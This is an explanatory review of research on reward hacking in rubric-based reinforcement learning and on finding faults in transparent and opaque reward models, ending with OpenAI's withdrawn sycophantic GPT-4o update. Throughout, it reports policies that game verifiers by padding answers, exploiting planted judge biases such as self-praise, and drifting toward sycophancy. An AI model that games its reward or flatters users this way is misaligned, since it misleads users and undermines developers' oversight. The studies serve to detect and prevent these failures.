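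Running a panel of three leading models at every check is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They let the policy see the rubric, had it write ten responses to a prompt, and measured how much less probable those responses became when they hid the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write the kind of answer the rubric describes without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer using the weak verifier could have used the gap to stop training near that peak, although the verifier's score did not reveal a problem.

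### When correct marks still reward worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether the rubric was incomplete by comparing the original medical model with the one trained under the strong verifier. The panel of three models first compared the responses using the rubric and favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the panel favoured the original on 78.4%. It also rated several qualities from 1 to 7.

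| Quality, judged without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% was on avoiding errors or other unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims.

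This explanation fits the theory of omitted attributes, but the evidence for it is correlational because the researchers did not change the balance of the rubrics and train again. Overall quality fell less on HealthBench prompts (from 4.64 to 4.41), and HealthBench's rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoidance. But the balance of those rubrics cannot explain the smaller fall, because the policy had not trained on them.

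Even the judges without the rubric had instructions in their prompt to look especially closely at factual errors and to rate a short, accurate answer above a long one with several mistakes. Some users might prefer the more complete answers, but Mahmoud and colleagues had no human ratings of overall quality. They also ran each training set-up only once.

### How the weighted sum contributes

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested one possible cause by keeping the criteria fixed and changing how the reward combined them. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each prompt. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria agreed by physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training on an ordinary weighted sum of the criteria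 raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria that applied.

To measure how strongly the weighted sum rewards easy additions, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A paraphrase changed the reward by about one point, so the effect of the deletion was no larger than the noise in the judging.

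They then grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. In the earlier bicarbonate example, a response that met every criterion except the correct dose scored 0.81. If the formula, the dose and the calculation formed one group, that response would lose all 2.7 of the group's points and score 0.49.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
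|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

A failure clause cancels a group's credit if the answer meets a stated condition, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping the criteria alone recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. All-or-nothing groups are also as easy to read as a weighted sum. The single overall rating did slightly better but is less transparent.

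Every version still scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness, so the weighted sum explains only part of the damage. The group scores are still added together, so adding material still raises the reward. Even with rewritten groups, responses averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

The effect also depended on the subject. Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Two judges who saw no rubric nearly always preferred the trained model's writing. The researchers do not know why writing improved.

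### Planting a bias to see when hacking starts

Ordinary verifiers have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell what a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one known bias at a time. In their system, CHERRL, one judge scores a response against the rubric and another checks it for a chosen feature. The reward is

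rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself and a fixed layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one from HealthBench. They counted hacking as starting at the first step where the bonus was inflating the reward and the feature was common among high-scoring responses. That step depends on the thresholds, so they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

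Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. It started much earlier when the feature occurred naturally in good responses. The researchers measured this association over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, the odds of finding the feature in a good response divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one.

| Planted preference | Prompts | Odds ratio | Hacking starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
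| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed layout | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

When good answers rarely contain a feature, training for quality discourages it, so the policy takes longer to learn to use it to raise the reward. On each set of prompts, hacking always started later when the ratio was lower, though this is based on only six runs. A short trial run could therefore miss hacking that starts late. No hacking appeared for blessings in the instruction prompts or for the fixed layout on HealthBench, possibly because the policy hardly ever produced them there and would have needed more training to find them.

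Once hacking starts, its speed seems to depend on how easily the policy can produce the feature. When prompted directly, Qwen3-4B used the required words every time but produced the fixed layout only 66% of the time. During training, the layout spread much more slowly than the other features.

Of the planted biases, self-praise did the most harm. The HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training without a planted bias, but fell to 36.1 when the judge rewarded self-praise. The rubrics in these experiments never mentioned the planted features, so nobody could have found the bias by reading the criteria.

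The hacking was detectable from the outputs. Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the training logs, including the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. By comparing early and late responses, the agent detected hacking in all six runs and dated its start with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six.

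### Hiding criteria during training

A rubric usually stays the same throughout training, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns reward every time. For instance, a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can earn credit for being "well-organized" on thousands of prompts. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make such tricks less reliable by hiding a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. Training compares several responses to the same prompt, so the method scores them all on the same remaining criteria.

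The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded responses to new prompts against the full rubrics. Without dropout, the 8B medical model showed the usual overoptimisation pattern. Its score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%.

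| Criteria hidden (8B model) | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden and 21.5 points with none hidden. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could afford the stronger judge and stopped at the right time would gain much less from dropout. Hiding 60% of the criteria made the medical results slightly worse than hiding none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the policy's current responses also did worse than no change, averaging 27.0% in medicine.

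Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria test for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Hiding similar criteria together raises this to 50% and improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects and at every model size.

The reason dropout works is less clear. On average it leaves the direction of training unchanged and only adds noise, mostly for responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues think this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks more than broad improvement, but they regard this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism. They also ran each condition only once. Dropout cannot add a missing criterion, so it does not directly address incomplete rubrics.

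### Repairing rubrics before training

Missing criteria matter most when the policy is already good. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors in ranking the best responses cause most of the harm under strong optimisation, because the optimal policy mostly produces high-scoring responses. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from prompts alone and compared their rankings with GPT-4.1's own preferences. The two agreed on 66.2% of pairs of weaker responses but only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones. The second figure can fall below 50% because the researchers counted ties as errors.

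Researchers refined rubrics by taking the two responses each rubric scored highest, asking GPT-4.1 what distinguished them, and turning the answer into new or sharper criteria. In one medical case, two good answers tied until the new rubric required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Repeating the process with four pairs raised agreement on stronger responses to between 47.9% and 49.2%. Policies trained on the original rubrics improved early and then declined rapidly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer.

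RubricArmor, which Yang and colleagues introduced in *Rubric Armor*, instead looks for bad answers that the rubric would accept. For example, a rubric that checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to one that also places Paris in Asia. The method alternates between attack and repair for up to seven rounds:

1. One language model writes a response that should pass every criterion but has a serious defect.
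2. The verifier confirms that the response gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms the defect.
3. Another model revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

Across nine sets of response pairs, the repaired rubrics averaged 77.1% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the *Chasing the Tail* method. On one benchmark, repair increased the average number of criteria only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the gain came mainly from better criteria.

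The researchers also trained three small policies on rubrics from each method, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. It led in every comparison that adjusted for length or style, which suggests the policies weren't just writing longer or more heavily formatted answers. This is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the researchers did not track a trusted score as training continued. The method depends on the judge that confirms each defect. If that judge misses a kind of error, the repaired rubric may still permit it.

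### Whether readable criteria are easier to exploit than an opaque score

Existing studies do not show that readable criteria are generally easier or harder to exploit than an opaque score. With both, trusted scores have risen and then fallen as optimisation continued. Rubrics are especially vulnerable to padding, because a policy can often gain points by mentioning more things. But opaque rewards have also encouraged long answers, lists and apologies.

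The closest comparisons do not establish whether written criteria resist exploitation better than opaque rewards. Viswanathan and colleagues compared a checklist with an opaque reward but did not test how either performed as optimisation increased. Zhang and colleagues report that 5,000 additional responses from outside the policy helped them write better rubrics but did not help a Bradley-Terry reward model guide training. They acknowledge that other researchers have successfully trained opaque reward models on much larger datasets. Their result therefore suggests that rubrics need less data, not that they resist exploitation better when both kinds of reward have enough.

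As with attribute scores, no direct test compares rubrics with an opaque reward on the same preferences and the same policy. In such a test, people would need to judge the results without seeing the criteria. The same language model would also need to serve as the verifier and as the starting point for the opaque reward. Otherwise, a difference could come from the models rather than the written criteria.

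The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a proof that any finite, fixed set of criteria will completely miss some possible true reward. This result applies to rubrics at least as clearly as to opaque scores, yet the survey argues that single-score rewards must fail in theory and that rubrics avoid the problem. Most rubric rewards also combine their criteria into a single number, and the policy optimises only that number.

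Written criteria make some failures easier to locate. *Open Rubric System* (2026) points out that a single score can hide which criterion drove a judgement and make debugging difficult. With a rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues could trace every wrongly awarded point to one criterion and read the verifier's stated reason for awarding it. They could also add up the weights and see how little of the reward depended on avoiding errors. But when the rubric omits a criterion, there is no wrongly awarded point to trace, and a bias like those planted in CHERRL may not correspond to any criterion. Finding these failures requires reading the policy's responses as well as the rubric.

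## Finding and correcting faults in transparent and opaque rewards

Developers can spot a fault in a readable reward before training any policy on it, and can correct it by changing a weight instead of collecting new preferences. In the clearest test so far, researchers saw that a fitted reward favoured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). After they penalised it, the models they trained were less swayed by users' opinions. Audits find faults in opaque rewards too, but often provide no way to remove them. Developers can't rely on either kind of reward to reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for.

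### A reward fitted to a constitution

Gaebler and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, into 329 criteria. Each has a definition, a scoring scale and the passage it came from. One criterion measures whether a clever argument moves the model towards breaking an absolute rule. A response scores 0 if the model holds firm, 1 if it wavers, and 2 if it breaks the rule or comes close.

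Each criterion had to describe a single behaviour, with a higher score always meaning more of it. The researchers therefore split "political balance" into two criteria: how fully a response argues the left-leaning side, and how fully it argues the right-leaning side. A single balance score could not have distinguished a response that argued both sides well from one that argued neither.

They used 89 criteria. They kept a criterion if its scores varied, in at least one experiment, at least as much as those of a yes-or-no item that applies to 10% of responses, or if they planned to change its weight.

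Three language models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each graded a set of responses on the 89 criteria. Each then read the whole constitution and ranked the same responses from best to worst. The researchers fitted the weights to about 800 rankings per model, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula. The chance that the first of n responses ranks top is

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + … + e^(rₙ)),

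where each r is a response's weighted sum of grades. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first response has a 67% chance of ranking top. The formula then applies again to the responses that remain.

As a check, the researchers compared the rankings with those of five opaque reward models. On prompts that set helpfulness against harm, the rank correlations were only 0.35–0.45 for GPT-OSS. For Gemma and Qwen, they were 0.69–0.91 when the signs of the reward's weights were restricted, and slightly higher when they were not. Agreement was lower on political questions, sycophancy and job recommendations. Gaebler and colleagues warn that closer agreement is not always better, because the opaque models may reward sycophancy.

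### A visible incentive for sycophancy

Praise is sometimes deserved, so a grader can't recognise sycophancy from the response alone. Gaebler and colleagues had the grader remove the user's opinion from the prompt and get a new response from the same model. The grader then scored how far the original response had moved towards what the user wanted to hear. A second criterion, "performative independence", covered movement in the opposite direction.

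The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the sycophancy weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive. Qwen's was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. People could find the fault by reading the model, as with the asthma rule in the pneumonia study.

The researchers then subtracted a penalty for both criteria from the reward. Suppose one piece of feedback has a reward of 2.0 and a sycophancy grade of 3, and another has a reward of 1.2 and a grade of 0. A penalty of 0.5 per point lowers the first reward to 0.5, so the second piece now scores higher.

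For each of 1,000 poems and mathematical solutions, the researchers used the corrected reward to choose among five pieces of feedback, each written to justify a different rating from 1 to 5. They fine-tuned the models on these choices, then had them rate the same text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models as the penalty grew. It also shrank for written arguments, which were not in the training data. Some of the gap remained, partly because the sycophancy grades were imprecise.

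The version with limits on signs prevents this kind of fault. It allows no positive weight on an undesirable behaviour and no negative weight on a desirable one, except that the weights on the two political criteria can have either sign. Developers can't apply such a rule to an ordinary linear head, because they don't know which of its thousands of inputs are desirable.

Changing other weights mostly had the intended effect. Rewarding conservative arguments over liberal ones moved all three models to the right, even on topics left out of training, and hardly affected how harmful their responses were. Rewarding helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more willing to assist with harmful requests. Sodhi and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether editing a rubric's criteria would reliably change the resulting policy. These experiments are early evidence that changing the weights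 can reliably change it.

However, the reward only chose from a fixed set of responses, so the models never searched for new ways to earn a high score, as a policy does in reinforcement learning. Such a policy might find a form of flattery that the grader misses, or exploit a behaviour that the rubric omits. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave this possibility open. They also trained only one model for each setting.

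### Why leaving information out can help

A reward can also resist a bias because it lacks the information needed to learn it. Gaebler and colleagues tested this by planting gender bias in preference labels. A model read a description of a person and recommended one of two jobs, one in which at least 90% of workers are women and one in which at most 10% are. The original labels favoured the stereotypical job in 52–58% of pairs. They then switched a growing share of the remaining labels until all of them favoured the stereotypical job.

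They then fitted rubric rewards and five opaque reward models to the altered labels, and used each to choose responses for fine-tuning. Models trained with the opaque rewards made many more stereotypical recommendations as the planted bias grew. The bias also spread to film recommendations, although the altered labels concerned only jobs. For models trained with the rubric rewards, the share of stereotypical recommendations changed little.

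The rubric measures whether a recommendation changes when the grader removes signs of the person's gender, but not which gender benefits. A weight on that criterion therefore can't directly favour stereotypical recommendations over ones that defy the stereotype. However, the comparison was not quite even, because the researchers fine-tuned the opaque models only on the job pairs but also fitted the rubric reward to about 600 unaltered rankings from their other experiments. Those extra rankings may have helped to steady its weights.

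Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, calculate how much bias a model should inherit. If the bias in the labels depends only on gender, the model adds to any bias it would have had with fair labels an amount equal to

(gap between men's and women's average label bias) × (how strongly the inputs reveal gender).

They tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They raised men's scores by an average of b points and lowered women's by the same amount, adding a gap of 2b. To measure the second factor, they changed the names, pronouns and other signs of gender in each application. When the model read the applications through an opaque text embedding, this changed the estimated probability that the applicant was male by 0.91 on average. With b = 1, the added gap should therefore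 raise the model's score for the male version of an application by 1.82 points relative to the female version. With inputs that changed the probability by only 0.1, the effect would be 0.2 points.

In their experiments, features based on expert-written criteria reduced the disparities between men and women, and the chosen applicants scored better on measures of quality. But leaving information out can also create bias. Even with unaltered scores, the embedding model favoured the female version of an application by about 0.64 points, though the estimate is uncertain. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings had missed something relevant to admission that was correlated with gender, so the model used gender as a substitute.

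A developer therefore needs a way to decide which inputs to leave out. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives a rule for models that are linear in the input being considered. That input should be excluded if, among cases that are alike on the other inputs, its correlations with the recorded label and with the true outcome have opposite signs.

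Their main example is neighbourhood as a predictor of crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. For the same reason, they are more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will therefore rate them as riskier, although they are probably less likely to offend. An extra input can mislead the model in this way only when the label errors are systematic. If the labels differ from the truth only by independent random noise, extra inputs generally help.

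Suppose that, among otherwise similar responses, people more often prefer those that agree with them, but agreement makes responses less useful. Leaving agreement out of the reward would lower its pairwise accuracy on people's choices but help it identify useful responses. Part of a transparent reward's measured loss of accuracy could therefore be a benefit. Developers usually have no record of true usefulness, so they have to judge whether it is. They can do this for a named criterion, but not for an unnamed quantity inside a network.

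### What audits of opaque rewards can find

An auditor can learn a lot about an opaque reward model by testing its scores. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models based on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those based on Gemma have about 256,000.

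Models from the same developer could differ greatly. One gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder" and its lowest to words for violence and slurs. Another scored "freedom" highly and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both ranked some words for minority groups near the bottom.

The researchers also compared the reward models with a website where over 12,000 people had ranked more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. Its users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it about 6,591st on average. The users are not a representative sample, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for these groups appear too often in the rejected responses used to teach harmlessness. They could not confirm this because developers document their training data poorly.

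All ten models ranked in the top 31 on RewardBench, so high benchmark accuracy did not rule out these faults. ArmoRM, one of the ten, had odd preferences despite its named attributes. Its answer to a similar question was the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

An exhaustive search becomes impractical for longer answers, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens forms about 16 billion two-token sequences. The researchers also did not test whether these preferences carry over to trained policies.

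Other audits look inside the network. Nadaf's tests with the reward-lens software showed that a component's contribution to a score can be a poor guide to its effect. For one pair of responses, a component in the last layer of a Skywork model contributed the most to the reward, 5.60 points, but swapping its activity had almost no effect. Swapping the matching component in the first layer changed the reward by 30.31 points. A developer who tried to fix a fault by altering the largest contributor might therefore change almost nothing. The evidence is limited because Nadaf ran the swaps on only three pairs of responses for each of two models. A full set of swaps took about 30 minutes per pair.

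Nadaf also looked for directions in the Skywork model's internal activity that represent concepts. Pushing the activity towards "confidence" raised the reward by 0.77 points per unit, and pushing it towards "hedging" raised it by 0.71. Because these concepts are nearly opposites, the directions probably capture something besides what their names describe. Outsiders can't use such methods on leading laboratories' private reward models, because they don't have access to the weights.

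### Removing a known bias from an opaque reward

If developers already suspect a bias, they can sometimes remove it without retraining the reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of public rankings. To find a direction for length, they averaged the final-layer activity for long correct answers and subtracted the average for short ones. If p is this direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activity for a new response, the corrected activity is

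h − (p·h)p.

For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The reward head then scores the response without the part of the activity that lies along p.

The older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. All five penalised expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Removing the relevant directions reduced these biases, and removing all of them at once lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

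However, a direction can also carry useful information. Another test measured the correlation between the level of confidence each model preferred in an answer and whether the model could pick the right answer. Fully removing the directions for stated confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

Sycophancy was harder to remove. The researchers chose questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added the user's answer to the prompt.

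| Reward model | Favoured agreeing with a wrong user | Favoured agreeing with a correct user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Fein and colleagues could not reduce harmful agreement by removing a direction without also reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems. Agreeing with a user who is right is a sign of a good response, and the models seem to represent both kinds of agreement similarly.

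Gaebler and colleagues separated the two by comparing responses with and without the user's opinion. Developers could probably subtract that sycophancy score from an opaque reward too, so the repair doesn't require making the whole reward readable. The rubric's advantage was its fitted weight, which showed that Gemma's reward needed the repair.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Such a fault reached users in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the withdrawn model "overly flattering or agreeable". The company's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

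The update changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

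The update generally did well on offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The company decided to launch the update because of the positive user results.

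The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account gives neither the signals' weights nor their scores for sycophantic responses, so we can only infer whether a readable reward would have revealed the fault. OpenAI was already combining several signals, and its developers knew they had added user ratings, but knowing a signal's name did not tell them everything it rewarded. Leakage in a named attribute score is the same problem.

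Suppose the main signal deducts 0.3 for a sycophantic response and user ratings add 0.4. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, sycophancy changes the total by −0.24 + 0.08 = −0.16. With equal weights, it changes the total by −0.15 + 0.20 = +0.05, so changing only the weights makes the combined reward higher for sycophantic responses.

A rubric fitted to the combined reward would probably have revealed such a change if it included a good measure of sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues found a similar incentive in Gemma's reward this way. Sodhi and colleagues also used a rubric to find mild sycophancy in a reward model trained on the preferences of people similar to ChatGPT users, and they compare it to the GPT-4o failure. Both studies came later and examined different rewards, so they show only that the approach is plausible.

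Even a clear warning might not have stopped the release, since OpenAI went ahead despite its testers' doubts. A positive weight on sycophancy would have been more specific than a feeling that something was off, but OpenAI would still have had to treat it as more important than the good user results. Testing the trained model directly for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem too, even with an opaque reward. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add such tests to its release process and block launches over behavioural problems even when user tests look good.
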